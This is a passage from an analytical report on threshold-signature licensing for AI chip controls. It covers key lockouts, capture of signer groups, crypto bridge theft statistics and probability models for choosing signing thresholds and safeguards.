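Some people would object to calling all of this an attack. The British government told Martin that decisions about public safety belong to "democratically elected governments and independent judges", not to technology companies. The prosecutors in Apple's case made a similar argument. They had a warrant, the phone's owner had agreed to the search, and Apple could ask the court for relief.

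The objection is strong for AI chips, because a group that could stop most of the world's advanced computing and answered to no court would have alarming power. Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the risks of governing AI through computing hardware, and recommend both substantive and procedural safeguards for every such control. If a regulator refused a hospital's licence out of spite or incompetence, most people would want a judge to be able to intervene.

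A court order can be lawful in one country and still amount to capture from the group's point of view. A US judge might lawfully order five US signers to license a military data centre that the treaty prohibits. The other members would have agreed to the 5-of-9 rule on the understanding that no single country could issue a licence alone.

Spreading the signers across countries meets much of the objection without exempting anyone from the law. A country's courts could still give orders to its signers, but they could obtain only as many approvals as the country had signers. Immunity for signers is harder to justify because it would remove the courts' power over them altogether.

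If the signers were spread across countries, however, courts in the hospital's own country could compel perhaps one or two of the five approvals it needs. The treaty would have to create an international tribunal that could hear the hospital's appeal and give orders to all nine signers, and governments would then have a reason to pressure the tribunal's judges.

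## Lost keys and missing signatures

A tribunal could order nine signers to license a hospital's chips, but they could not comply if five of them had lost their keys. Such lockouts get less attention than thefts, probably because nobody profits from them, but they can cost as much. A lockout in 2017 left owners unable to access roughly $160 million of cryptocurrency.

### An election nobody could count

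The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main professional body for academic cryptographers, elects its leaders through an online voting system called Helios. In 2025, three trustees each held a share of the key for decrypting the result, and all three shares were required (a 3-of-3 rule). One missing share would block decryption, just as it would block signing in a 3-of-3 signature scheme.

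Voting closed on 16 November. Two trustees supplied their part of the decryption, but the third, Moti Yung, had lost his private key, so nobody could find out who had won. The IACR called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake", according to Turner in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*. It voided the election, Yung resigned as a trustee, and members voted again from 21 November to 20 December, a delay of about five weeks. Most lockouts are harder to repair, because few groups can ask everyone to do the same thing again.

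The IACR had required all three trustees so that no two could collude. heise online's *WTF* remarks that the cryptographers apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. For the rerun, the IACR adopted a 2-of-3 rule and clearer written procedures. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026) cites the case as evidence that cryptographically sound systems can fail for operational reasons.

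After *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) reported the new 2-of-3 rule, readers objected that two trustees could now collude. One reader suggested a 3-of-5 rule instead. Collusion would still take three trustees, and the system would survive the loss of two keys, but the IACR would have to find two more trustees.

Helios's method of creating keys also helps explain the 3-of-3 rule. In *REACTIVE*, Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira describe how each trustee makes a key pair alone and anyone can then combine the public keys into one. This takes about a dozen lines of code, which an expert can check on the spot, but decryption needs every private key. For a lower threshold, the trustees must also exchange secret pieces, so the program is much longer and easier to get wrong. Benaloh and colleagues found that one published protocol of this kind was insecure if most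 of the trustees were dishonest.

They also describe a simpler fix for three trustees sitting round a table. Each trustee gives a copy of their key to the person on their left. Any two trustees then hold all three keys between them, so the group has a 2-of-3 rule without any new mathematics.

### Two missing shares at StakeHound

The company StakeHound staked customers' ether, depositing it with the Ethereum network to earn rewards. The key for withdrawing the ether was split into four shares, and any withdrawal required three of them. In 2021 two of the shares became unusable, so 38,178 ether, worth about $75 million at the time, could not be withdrawn.

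StakeHound blames Fireblocks, the security company that later disclosed the BitForge flaws. In a statement quoted in The Block's *Staking company serves Fireblocks with a lawsuit over private keys*, StakeHound says Fireblocks held two of the shares, did not back up the keys needed to decrypt them, and then lost those keys. Fireblocks replies that it was only helping with a one-off research project outside its normal service. It says StakeHound generated the keys and, against Fireblocks' advice, used them without first leaving a backup with a third party. The Block adds that Fireblocks had set a 14-day limit for making that backup, and that StakeHound had not said whether it made one.

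StakeHound sued Fireblocks in Tel Aviv in 2021. In 2023, the bankrupt lender Celsius sued StakeHound to recover $150 million in several cryptocurrencies. Blockworks' *Celsius sues StakeHound to recoup $150M MATIC, ETH and DOT* reports that part of the claim concerned 35,000 ether tied to the lost keys. Sullivan (2023), in *Celsius Is In Settlement Talks On Ch. 11 TRO Changes*, reports settlement talks that September over an order barring StakeHound from transferring assets. Neither lawsuit appears to have a publicly reported final outcome.

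Whoever was at fault, a 3-of-4 group can lose only one share and still sign, but according to StakeHound, a single company held two. The limit from the bridge thefts also applies here, so no operator should hold more than n − k shares, which in this case is one.

Fireblocks discovered the problem on 29 April 2021, when it could not decrypt the shares in its backup during a scheduled recovery drill. It stopped further deposits to the address, so the drill prevented a larger loss. If the companies had run the same drill before the first deposit, they could have replaced the key.

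### A deleted program at Parity

The owners of 587 shared wallets lost access to their ether in November 2017 without losing any keys. Each wallet had its own k-of-n rule, but they all relied on one program, written by Parity Technologies, to carry out their owners' instructions. Parity had never registered itself as the program's owner, which allowed a user known as devops199 to become the owner and delete the program.

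Proskauer's *When Smart Contracts Are Outsmarted* notes that Parity had not completed the registration, although somebody had recommended in August that it do so. Crowdfund Insider's *Parity Publishes Post Mortem on devops199 Hack* puts the frozen holdings at 513,774 ether, worth $172 million, while CoinDesk's *Parity Team Publishes Postmortem on $160 Million Ether Freeze* gives a lower value in its title.

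The owners could still produce signatures, but no program remained to act on them. The cryptocurrency researcher Patrick McCorry, quoted by Fortune (2017), said that only a change to Ethereum itself could restore the wallets. Ethereum's users had agreed to such a change after the theft from The DAO a year earlier, but this time they could not agree, and the ether stayed frozen.

A faulty update could do the same to flexHEG devices. If it damaged the part of the firmware that checks signatures, the devices might reject every later update, including the repair. Spare keys would not help. Engineers normally guard against this by letting a device go back to its previous version, but designers of chip controls want to block rollbacks so that owners can't escape new rules. Testing each update on a few hundred chips first would avoid most of that conflict, though it would cause some delay.

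### How ICANN guards the internet's root key

The domain name system, which finds the numeric address for a name such as example.org, is a better-run example. Computers check signatures to make sure nobody has forged the answer, and the chain of signatures starts from a single root key. ICANN keeps this key at two guarded sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. About every three months, staff and outside volunteers called trusted community representatives meet at one of the sites to sign the working keys for the next quarter.

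Under the rules in force in 2020, using the root key required at least three of the seven representatives assigned to a site. Restoring it from an encrypted backup required five of a separate group of seven. Signing could therefore continue with four of a site's representatives missing, while misusing the recovery process would have required more people than signing did.

*DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe* (Schneier, 2020) describes a ceremony in which everyone present checks each step, the public can watch live, and the participants then seal the equipment back in the safes. On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony, one of the safes in California would not open. IANA, the ICANN department that runs the ceremonies, reported in *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) that staff found the fault during routine maintenance.

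ICANN could have used its Virginia site, which is a complete replica (Davies, 2020, *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*), but it chose to repair the safe. A locksmith spent two full working days drilling out the lock (The Register, 2020). By Saturday the safe was open and the ceremony was about to start (Davies, 2020, *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*).

The ceremony was about three days late. Internet users would not have noticed, because the signatures were for the quarter beginning in April and ICANN had roughly six weeks to spare.

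The pandemic was a greater threat because it kept away the people needed for the ceremony. Domain Incite reported that without another ceremony the signatures would run out at the start of July 2020, and computers that require valid signatures might then have failed to find signed websites. ICANN moved the April ceremony from Virginia to California and kept attendance to a minimum. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* reports that four representatives sent the keys to their safe deposit boxes to staff, who acted for them. The staff also produced enough signatures for nine months instead of three, which moved the next deadline to the end of March 2021.

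Both measures made capture easier. Three representatives' cards were enough to use the key, so for a while ICANN's staff could have signed without any outsider in the room. Because the signing was done nine months ahead, bad signatures from a misused ceremony could have stayed valid until the following spring. ICANN's board approved the plan beforehand, and the company had announced it publicly, which reduced the risk of abuse by staff but did not restore the threshold.

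ICANN had more participants than the minimum, a second site, regular checks and several weeks to fix problems, though its participants were no more expert than the IACR's.

### Four causes of the same lockout

For a chip that stops when its licence expires, a lost key, a jammed safe, a late meeting and a deliberate refusal all look the same. They call for different repairs:

| Cause | Example | When signing can resume | Would a backup of the key help? |
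|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | IACR, StakeHound | never with the lost key | yes |
| Accident | ICANN's jammed safe | after the repair | yes, if it is somewhere else |
| Missed deadline | the pandemic, had ICANN not changed its plans | when enough signers can meet | no, because the signers still have to meet |
| Refusal | a state demanding concessions | when the signer gives in or the others do | only if somebody else can use it, which removes the veto |

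A threshold group can replace lost key shares, so losses need not add up over the years. If three members of a 5-of-9 group lose their shares, the other six can issue new ones to everybody without touching the chips. The group is in danger only if five shares are lost before it does this. With a multisignature list fixed in the circuit, nobody can replace a lost key.

Unlike the other causes of missing signatures, refusal may be the purpose of the scheme. Under Buterin's proposal, three international bodies could pause the world's AI chips by not signing. Any safeguard that automatically restarts the chips when signatures are missing would also end such a pause. A signed refusal wouldn't solve this, because a chip's owner could stop it from reaching the chip.

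A chip can be locked out even when every signer is available and willing to sign. In Petrie's off-switch design, each security block loses its remaining allowance when the chip loses power. One of his alternative blocks also uses one bit of permanent memory for each licence. He suggests 2,000 bits to cover daily licences for five years, which leaves about 175 spare. If a chip restarted every two days and needed an extra licence each time, the memory would fill after about three years and eight months, and the block could then accept no more licences from anyone.

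### Hospitals and power grids

The published designs hardly discuss essential services that come to depend on controlled chips. A hospital that used AI to read scans or monitor patients' vital signs would probably rent the computing from a large data centre instead of owning the chips. If that data centre's licences expired, hundreds of hospitals could lose the service at once. Staff could go back to reading scans themselves if their hospital still employed enough people who knew how.

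Power grids have a worse problem. Suppose an operator uses AI chips to balance supply and demand, and a blackout cuts power to the data centre. Under the off-switch design, the chips can't help with the recovery until they receive new licences, and the network that carries them may also have no power. Petrie suggests using satellite links, or carrying the requests and licences by hand on storage devices. With 1,000 blocks in each chip, a courier would have to take out 1,000 random numbers and bring back 1,000 licences for every chip. The chips would presumably have to stay on until the courier returned, because after another restart they would need licences for different numbers.

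Dependence also makes refusing to sign more powerful. A government that can shut down other countries' hospitals by withholding a signature has strong leverage to demand something in return, perhaps approval of a rule change that the others oppose, so a lockout can lead to a capture. Dependence may also discourage honest signers from ordering a pause they think is necessary, because they know who will be hurt.

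Keeping essential services on ordinary hardware would avoid much of this. Where that isn't practical, the group could at least make licences expire on different days, so that a signing failure stops a few chips first and gives everyone else some warning. Essential users could also keep licensed spares, since in Petrie's design a spare that is switched on but idle keeps its allowance. But a developer expecting a pause could stockpile allowance in the same way, up to whatever maximum the designers permit.

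### What the remedies cost

The value of a backup copy of each key depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose that each stored copy has a 5% chance of being stolen in a year and a 5% chance of being lost, that these events are independent, and that nobody replaces a key during the year.

| Rule | Copies of each key | Chance of capture by theft | Chance of lockout by loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-of-9 | 1 | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
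| 5-of-9 | 2 | 1 in 1,300 | less than 1 in a billion |
| 9-of-9 | 1 | less than 1 in a billion | 37% |
| 9-of-9 | 2 | about 1 in a billion | 2% |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. A group that requires unanimity badly needs backups, and its risk of capture stays low even with them. In a 5-of-9 group, lockout is already improbable without second copies, and adding them makes capture more than 20 times as likely.

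Giving members copies of each other's shares can also make capture easier. If nine members followed the round-the-table method, each holding a neighbour's share as well as their own, three members could have the five shares needed for capture, which would otherwise take five members. Lockout would take six members instead of five. Encrypting the copies so that only their owners can read them would prevent easier capture, but each owner would then have another key to lose, and a loss of that kind hurt StakeHound's customers.

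**Reserve signers.** Adding two reserves to a 5-of-9 group gives a 5-of-11 rule. The chips can't check whether there is an emergency, so the reserves count as full signers from the first day. Seven members would have to fail before the group could no longer sign, but an attacker would still need only five and would have eleven to choose from. With a 6-of-11 rule, both capture and lockout would take six members, one more than under the original 5-of-9 rule.

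Reserves may also be easier to deceive than regular signers. Benaloh and colleagues observe that election trustees often just press the buttons they are told to press, on devices and software that someone else supplied. A reserve called in once in five years, during a crisis, is likely to do the same.

**Longer licences and earlier signing.** Longer licences protect chips from signing delays only if the signers plan to renew them early. A three-day delay, like the one caused by ICANN's safe, would stop chips that need a new licence twice a day. Chips with week-long licences would keep running only if the signers had planned to sign the next one at least three days before the old one expired.

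Each day that licences are signed in advance delays a pause by a day. Suppose each licence lasts seven days and the group signs it four days before it takes effect. If the members decide on a pause just after signing, the chips can keep running for another eleven days. If somebody deceives the signers into issuing one wrongful licence, it allows seven days of computing. If a chip-licensing group held nine months of signatures in advance, as ICANN did, it would have no usable pause at all.

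**Extension by a majority.** The extension rule in the flexHEG proposals helps with all four causes of lockout, but it makes secret extensions possible. It doesn't help if too few keys remain to produce even the smaller number of signatures.

A baseline mode that lets locked chips run small or permanently approved jobs is probably the best protection for hospitals, because it works without any signatures and still prevents large training runs. It adds little risk of capture as long as the permitted jobs are harmless, which is harder to guarantee for a job that runs a powerful finished model than for one that reads scans. The approval would also have to name an exact version of the software, so a hospital could not update its scan reader during a lockout, even to fix errors.

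### Recovery keys count as signers

Many groups would want a backup in case too many keys are lost, such as a master key in a vault. Chips would accept a licence signed with the master key just as they accept any other valid licence. Anyone who can use that key can therefore capture the scheme without the regular signers, so the group has to include the key's holders when it assesses the risk of capture.

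Starting from a 5-of-9 group, and assuming that the recovery holders are all different people from the nine signers, the numbers are:

| Recovery arrangement | Fewest holders needed for capture | Fewest failures needed for lockout |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 5 |
| one master key with the manufacturer | 1 | 6 |
| five recovery holders, any three of whom can act | 3 | 8 |
| seven recovery holders, any five of whom can act | 5 | 8 |

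The master key lets the group survive one more failure, but anyone who can steal it or order the manufacturer to use it can bypass the 5-of-9 rule with that key alone. The last arrangement uses the same 5-of-7 threshold as ICANN's recovery group. It survives as many failures as the one above it without making capture any easier, because its threshold is no lower than the regular signers'.

The recovery holders must also be separate from the signers. If five of the seven worked for governments that already had a signer in the group, a government that could compel its signer could probably compel its recovery holder too. Giving the job to the nine signers themselves, with a higher threshold of seven, would not help, because once five of them had lost everything, only four would be left to attempt the recovery.

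Recovery holders have so little to do that nobody may notice when one of them dies, moves away or loses a card. The group would need to call them together every year or so and have them restore from backup a test key that no real chip accepts. A full rehearsal would also include powering up a rack of test chips from a fully unpowered state with the normal network switched off.

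## What loss statistics and surveys of signer groups show

Individual cases show how signer groups fail, but not how often. Estimating the failure rate requires a systematic list of failures and a count of the groups that kept working. Researchers now have fairly good lists of failures for cryptocurrency bridges, but nobody seems to have published the count.

### Two catalogues of bridge attacks

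*Lessons Not Learned* (Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand, 2026) lists 72 attacks on bridges between June 2021 and July 2026, with reported losses of $3.52 billion. It sorts them by whether the bridge's code worked as its developers intended. At Wormhole, a bug in the program that checked signatures let a thief take about $320 million, even though every signer's key stayed safe. At Ronin, the code worked as intended, so the fault lay in how the company had set up the bridge.

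Code bugs account for 43 of the attacks and $1.93 billion in losses, and set-up failures for 29 attacks and $1.59 billion. Since 2023, however, set-up failures have caused 88% of the losses.

*Attack Patterns in Cross-chain Bridges* (Samiha, Rahman and Mukta, 2026) covers only attacks from January 2022 to August 2026 in which somebody lost money. It sorts them by the kind of trust the attacker broke, for example by forging a proof or using somebody's genuine credentials.

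| | Ahmadvand and colleagues | Samiha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 72, including 7 without a loss | 48, on 43 systems |
| Total losses | $3.52 billion | $2.68 billion |
| Category closest to stolen signer keys | "quorum compromise": 11 attacks | "credential seizure": 13 attacks |
| Losses in that category | $1.10 billion (31%) | $1.07 billion (40%) |

The two categories contain different thefts, though they look similar. Credential seizure includes thefts of a single administrator's key, which Ahmadvand and colleagues count separately. They attribute the Shibarium and Force Bridge thefts to stolen signer keys, while Samiha and colleagues attribute Shibarium to borrowed voting power and Force Bridge to hijacked infrastructure. The $200 million theft from Mixin, the second largest in Ahmadvand and colleagues' category, is missing from Samiha and colleagues' catalogue, presumably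 because it excludes companies that hold coins for customers.

The percentages also depend on how researchers value tokens that a thief created without backing. When Samiha and colleagues leave out three large valuations of such tokens, the share of losses from stolen credentials rises from 40% to 72%. Valuations differ even for Ronin's stolen coins, which are listed at $540 million in one catalogue and $625 million in the other.

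### What the thieves needed

Two of the 11 quorum compromises, Garden Finance and QANX, did not involve a real k-of-n group because each relied on a single key. Ahmadvand and colleagues also count the thefts at Anyswap, THORChain and Gravity Bridge as code bugs in their totals, although their detailed tables describe all three as failures of a signer group. Removing the first two cases and adding these three gives 12 captured groups, which together lost about $1.11 billion.

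In nine of the 12 cases, one operator reportedly controlled enough keys to sign or kept them in one place. A single company ran all the validators that signed at Force Bridge. Shibarium kept ten of its 12 validator keys in one cloud account, and a thief took Poly Network's keys from a single software build system. Early reports left it unclear who ran AFX's seven validators, but AFX said on 31 July that it ran them all through one internal control system with power over every machine.

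At Anyswap and THORChain, flaws in the signing process exposed the whole key, and nobody has published a cause for Gravity Bridge. Two of the nine cases are uncertain, because Mixin's signing arrangements are unclear and Orbit Bridge's operator disputes that anyone stole its validators' keys. But none of the published accounts describes a thief who broke into k separate organizations one after another. Like the detailed case reports, the catalogue suggests that concentration and shared software matter more than the threshold.

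In 13 of the 29 bridge set-up failures, one key or one verifier was enough, so there was no threshold to defeat. The median loss in those 13 was about $4 million, compared with $82 million in the nine that required several signatures. This doesn't mean that single keys are safer, because people guarding large sums are more likely to require several signatures, and thieves will probably work harder to steal large sums.

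### What a withdrawal limit would have saved

Ahmadvand and colleagues also calculate how much a thief could take if the bridge had a withdrawal limit and an emergency stop. As long as the thief can't disable either, the most they can take is:

initial allowance + refill rate × time until the stop

With an allowance of $1 million that refills at $1 million a day, and a stop after one hour, the maximum loss per incident is $1.04 million. In the model, these two controls reduce total losses from $3.52 billion to $123 million.

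An hour is optimistic, since Sky Mavis took six days to notice the Ronin theft. But under the same formula, that loss would have been limited to $7 million even with a six-day delay. A firm limit is useful even when the defenders are slow, provided the stolen signatures can't also raise it.

The timing of thefts also gives some support for waiting periods. In seven thefts with known timing, the attacker first made a privileged change, such as naming a new owner, and then took the money. In four, the theft followed within an hour. An alert alone would probably have come too late, but a two-day delay on the change would have given the defenders a chance to respond.

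### Counting thefts and counting money

The number of attacks and the amount stolen have moved quite differently, as Samiha and colleagues' yearly figures show:

| Year | Attacks | Total loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10 | $1,895 million | $90.0 million |
| 2023 | 3 | $213 million | $86.8 million |
| 2024 | 8 | $116 million | $3.8 million |
| 2025 | 8 | $24 million | $2.7 million |
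| 2026, to August | 19 | $427 million | $4.3 million |

Ten attacks account for 92% of the losses in this catalogue. The Kelp theft makes up about two thirds of the 2026 total, so if it had failed, 2026 would have looked fairly mild despite its 19 attacks.

Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, publishes annual figures for crypto thefts of every kind. Its total for 2025 was more than $3.4 billion by early December, including $1.5 billion from Bybit (Asia Times). Three thefts accounted for more than two thirds of the money (Fortune, 2025), and the largest was over 1,000 times the median (Finance Magnates, *Crypto Hacks, Theft Hit $3.4B in 2025, North Korea is Top Threat*).

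At the other extreme, 158,000 thefts from personal wallets cost a combined $713 million, about 21% of the total stolen in 2025, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise*. Excluding the Bybit theft, their share would have been 37%.

Chainalysis's categories also don't match the distinctions that matter for a signer group, such as whether thieves stole keys or deceived signers. It attributes 88% of the money stolen in the first quarter of 2025 to compromised private keys. That figure must include the Bybit theft in February, because if Bybit were in the remaining 12%, the quarter's total would be at least $12.5 billion, far more than thieves took in the whole year. Yet Bybit's signers kept their keys and approved a disguised transaction. The 88% is therefore weak evidence for buying stronger key storage, which would not have stopped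 the Bybit theft.

Chainalysis had not yet published its figures for 2026 in early December. The Binance theft in October will dominate them, since its $6.3 billion is almost twice the total for 2025. That theft was not a failure of a k-of-n group.

### What signer groups look like in practice

Surveys of signer groups are older and less complete than the lists of thefts. *BlockSci* (2017) found that multisignature addresses held about 13% of all bitcoin in August 2017. *Wallet Contracts on Ethereum* (2020) counted 13,370 copies of one popular shared wallet. Six creators made more than half of them, and the count does not show how many separate groups used them. *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* (2025) gives 2-of-3 and 3-of-5 as common choices.

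There doesn't seem to be a published figure for how many shared wallets have k equal to 1, and blockchain records alone are not enough to calculate one reliably. A wallet that appears to have one owner may belong to a group that uses a threshold signature. When Ahmadvand and colleagues reviewed 37 tokens and reported apparent single keys, the teams' most common objection was that several people actually controlled the key. Conversely, nine listed public keys may all belong to one company.

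Security councils like Arbitrum's are easier to study. Each oversees a rollup, which is a network that processes transactions separately and records the results on another blockchain, usually Ethereum. L2BEAT's *Security Councils in Practice* (2026) describes five of them:

| Rollup | Council approvals needed | Absences that block the council | How members got their seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum | 9 of 12 | 4 | election by token holders |
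| Optimism | 10 of 13 | 4 | election |
| Celo | 6 of 8 | 3 | no election |
| Taiko | 7 of 9 in an emergency | 3 | the company chose them |
| Scroll, since dissolved | 9 of 12 | 4 | the company chose them |

These thresholds are all between 75% and 78% of the members, higher than in a typical shared wallet, so a few absences can block a council. At Optimism and Celo, a separate organization must also approve upgrades, so it can block them alone. High thresholds also slow councils down. Arbitrum's council usually needs at least 24 hours to act, partly because most members check proposals with their own tools. L2BEAT recommends leaving emergency pauses to someone other than the council.

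Council members' independence varies more than the signing thresholds do. Taiko's council includes employees of Taiko Labs, though L2BEAT does not say how many. Base, another rollup, requires each member of its council to represent a separate organization. At Scroll, the company dissolved the council unilaterally, without holding the vote that L2BEAT thinks it should have held. A list of losses would not include this dissolution, because it involved no theft or lost key.

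Some signers belong to several councils. L2BEAT's *Security Council Elections* describes one candidate for Arbitrum's council who already sat on Optimism's and Polygon's, and another, the security firm Cyfrin, that belonged to several councils. A member of Optimism's council declared in its *Security Council Communication Thread* that he signed on behalf of Base. Experienced signers are useful, but a thief who compromised one of them might gain a signature in three groups. Nobody appears to have published a full count of these overlaps, or of councils with fewer independent members than their rules require.

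### A failure rate without a denominator

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of group-years. Ten groups observed for three years make 30 group-years. No available source gives the number of group-years for bridges, shared wallets or councils. Samiha and colleagues have no data on how many bridges were active in each year, so they warn against treating the rise in attacks in 2026 as a rise in the attack rate.

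The nearest substitute is *SoK: Cross-Chain Bridging Architectural Design Flaws and Mitigations*, by Notland, Li and Nowostawski, which reviews 64 bridges and 31 exploits from 2021 to 2023. The 31 exploits include code bugs, and researchers are more likely to write about a bridge after a theft, so these counts don't show that half of all bridges failed.

The 64 can still serve as a rough guide to scale. Ahmadvand and colleagues' catalogue covers about 5.2 years and contains the 12 captures counted above. The rate then depends on how many signer groups were running bridges at a typical moment:

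| Assumed number of groups | Group-years | Captures per group per year |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 165 | 7.3% |
| 64 | 331 | 3.6% |
| 200 | 1,033 | 1.2% |

A reasonable first guess is that a few percent of bridge signer groups are captured each year, but the true rate could easily be outside this range. It is also an average over very different groups. In most of the captured groups, one operator controlled many of the keys, so groups with truly separate members may be captured much less often. Calculating their rate would require knowing how many such groups exist, which is even harder to find out.

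The councils' record is too short to be much help in estimating how often they fail. L2BEAT wrote in July 2026 that attacks on council members had not succeeded so far. But if its five councils had each operated for two years (ten council-years in total), and each had a 26% chance of failing per year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no failures (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

L2BEAT's statement also depends on what counts as a council. It does not cover the theft three months earlier from Drift, which also had a Security Council but is a trading service, not a rollup.

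Even the number of lockouts is unknown. Ahmadvand and colleagues leave out a 2023 halt at Shibarium because nobody had attacked it, and Samiha and colleagues include only incidents in which an attack caused a loss. Both catalogues record Multichain only as a theft, although its team had been locked out weeks earlier. Single cases such as StakeHound and Parity do not show how common lockouts are.

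### Which failures the lists miss

Case reports are a better guide than the statistics to losses caused by deceiving signers, because the bridge catalogues omit almost all of them. The main cases happened at exchanges and other services. Ahmadvand and colleagues explicitly exclude Radiant because its loss did not involve a false message between blockchains. Bybit, WazirX, Radiant and Drift together lost about $2.1 billion, nearly twice as much as the 12 captured bridge groups.

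Attackers' choices also affect the totals. Bridges lost $24 million in 2025, less than 1% of Chainalysis's total for all cryptocurrency theft. Bridge security may have improved, or the most capable thieves may have preferred exchanges. According to The Record, Chainalysis blames North Korea for 76% of the money stolen from cryptocurrency services that year, so a change in one government's priorities could alter the totals considerably.

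The loss data also leave out bridges that have never been hacked. Ahmadvand and colleagues could see the relevant weakness in public blockchain data before 21 of the 29 set-up failures, but they developed their test from the same thefts and had no unhacked bridges for comparison. Many unhacked bridges may have the same weaknesses, in which case an owner who found one would learn little about the chance of a theft.

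Some bridge failures may be the mistakes of a new industry, but experience has not eliminated them so far. All 20 set-up failures since 2023 were of a kind that had already occurred by the end of 2022. New problems can also arise as a system ages. In 2025, a thief used a key left over from launching Yala's token to connect a counterfeit bridge, then waited 32 days before taking $7.6 million.

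## An estimate for AI compute

The bridge record suggests that thieves capture a few percent of signer groups each year, but it mixes groups of separate organizations with groups whose keys were all in one company's account. A simple model can separate the two. Nobody has measured the inputs for AI chips, so the values below are illustrative, and the results are more useful for comparing designs and safeguards than as forecasts.

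### Nine independent signers

Let p be the chance that an attacker gets one particular signer's approval during a year, whether by theft, deception or force. If all signers have the same p and fail independently of each other, then:

P(capture) = Σ from j = k to n of C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j signers from n. The formula adds up the chances that exactly k signers fail, exactly k + 1 fail, and so on up to n.

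In a 5-of-9 group with a p of 5%, there are 126 ways to choose five signers from nine, so the chance that exactly five fail in a year is 126 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95⁴, or 0.0032%. Six or more failures add about 0.0001%. The total is 0.0033% a year, or about one capture every 30,000 years.

This result is very sensitive to p. If p is 10% instead of 5%, the chance of capture rises 27-fold, to 0.089%.

The formula also counts only failures within the same year, which is right if the group renews its key shares annually. If the chip's circuit instead contains a fixed list of keys, stolen keys stay useful. After five years, each key has a 23% chance of having been stolen, and a thief has a 3.3% chance of having at least five of the nine. With annual renewal, the chance of a capture over the same five years is 0.017%.

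### When one operator holds several keys

Now suppose one operator holds several of the nine keys, and an attacker who gets into its systems obtains all the keys it holds. The operator has the same 5% chance of failing as each of the other signers.

| Keys held by the largest operator | Chance of capture in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0033% |
| 2 | 0.019% |
| 3 | 0.16% |
| 4 | 1.1% |
| 5 | 5% |

If one operator holds four keys, the attacker must compromise that operator (a 5% chance) and at least one of the five other signers (a 23% chance), which gives about 1.1%. If the operator holds five keys, the chance is 5% regardless of the other four signers.

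The same table applies to a government that can compel several signers, if the chance that it decides to do so is 5%. A group in which one operator holds four keys is still within the limit of k − 1 described earlier, but it is about 340 times as likely to be captured as a group with nine separate operators.

### When one failure reaches every signer

If the nine operators are separate again but there is a 1% yearly chance of a common-cause failure, such as a flaw in software they all use, the total chance of capture is about 1.0%, some 300 times the figure for independent signers. Almost all of that chance comes from common-cause failures.

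This approach comes from nuclear safety engineering. Reactors have spare pumps and generators in case one fails, and a single cause can disable all of them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, describes several ways to model this in a handbook for its risk analysts. The simplest is the beta factor model, which divides a component's total chance of failure, Q, into two parts:

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

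The first part covers failures of that component alone, and the second covers failures that disable the whole group. If each signer has a 5% chance of failing and β is 20%, the second part is 1%, and the chance of capture is again about 1.0%. Even if β is 1%, the chance of capture is 0.053%, 16 times the figure for independent failures.

Reactor operators have mostly replaced the beta model with more detailed ones, but according to the NRC's handbook, it is still useful where there is little information about common-cause failures. There is little such information for signer groups.

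The NRC uses the alpha factor model, which also covers failures that affect only part of a group. The first alpha factor is the share of recorded failures that hit exactly one component, the second is the share that hit exactly two, and so on. To calculate these factors for signer groups, researchers would need records of incidents such as the theft of two out of nine keys where nothing else happened. Such records are seldom published.

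The nuclear record gives a rough idea of how much separation helps. The NRC has recorded 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021, and in a preliminary review only about 10% involved similar components in different reactor units. For now, its analysts multiply the usual common-cause figures by 0.1 for failures across units. If placing signers in separate institutions reduced their 1% figure by the same factor, to 0.1%, the chance of capture would still be about 30 times what it would be if signers failed independently.

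A tenfold reduction is probably too generous for signers. Unlike wear in pumps, attacks are deliberate, and an attacker who finds a flaw at one institution will try it at the others.

Different equipment can also contain the same weak part. In 1998, at the Sequoyah nuclear plant, the packing failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps, although the two types were supposed to back each other up. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026), which studies committees of AI agents that check each other's work, cites experiments showing that separately written programs cannot be assumed to fail independently either.

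Pumps and valves may be a poor guide to software in other ways. A separate NRC report recommends adding failures of digital control systems to the commission's data collection, so even nuclear engineers are still building the relevant record.

### Comparing safeguards

The model can compare ways to protect a 5-of-9 group with a 5% risk for each signer and a 1% risk of a shared failure:

| Change | Chance of capture in a year |
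|---|---|
| None | 1.003% |
| Raise the threshold from five to seven | 1.000% |
| Halve each signer's own risk | 1.000% |
| Halve the risk of a shared failure | 0.503% |
| Use three unrelated programs, with three signers on each | 0.13% |

Raising the threshold and improving each signer's security barely change the total, because neither affects the shared failure. With three programs, attackers have three chances to find a flaw, but a flaw in one exposes only three keys, and they still need two more. The last row assumes the programs have nothing important in common. If they share a component with a 0.5% yearly chance of failing, the total rises to about 0.6%.

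A higher threshold also makes a lockout more likely. Suppose each signer has a 5% chance of losing its key as well as a 5% chance of having it stolen, all independently. Moving from 5-of-9 to 6-of-9 then reduces the expected harm only if a capture is more than 19 times as bad as a lockout. Moving from 6-of-9 to 7-of-9 is worthwhile only if a capture is more than 6,859 times as bad. (The 19 is 0.95 divided by 0.05, and 6,859 is 19 cubed.)

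*Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* treats the same choice from the viewpoint of a bitcoin owner, who loses the same amount whether a thief takes the coins or the keys disappear. In its main example, the best threshold is:

√(1/a − 1/b)

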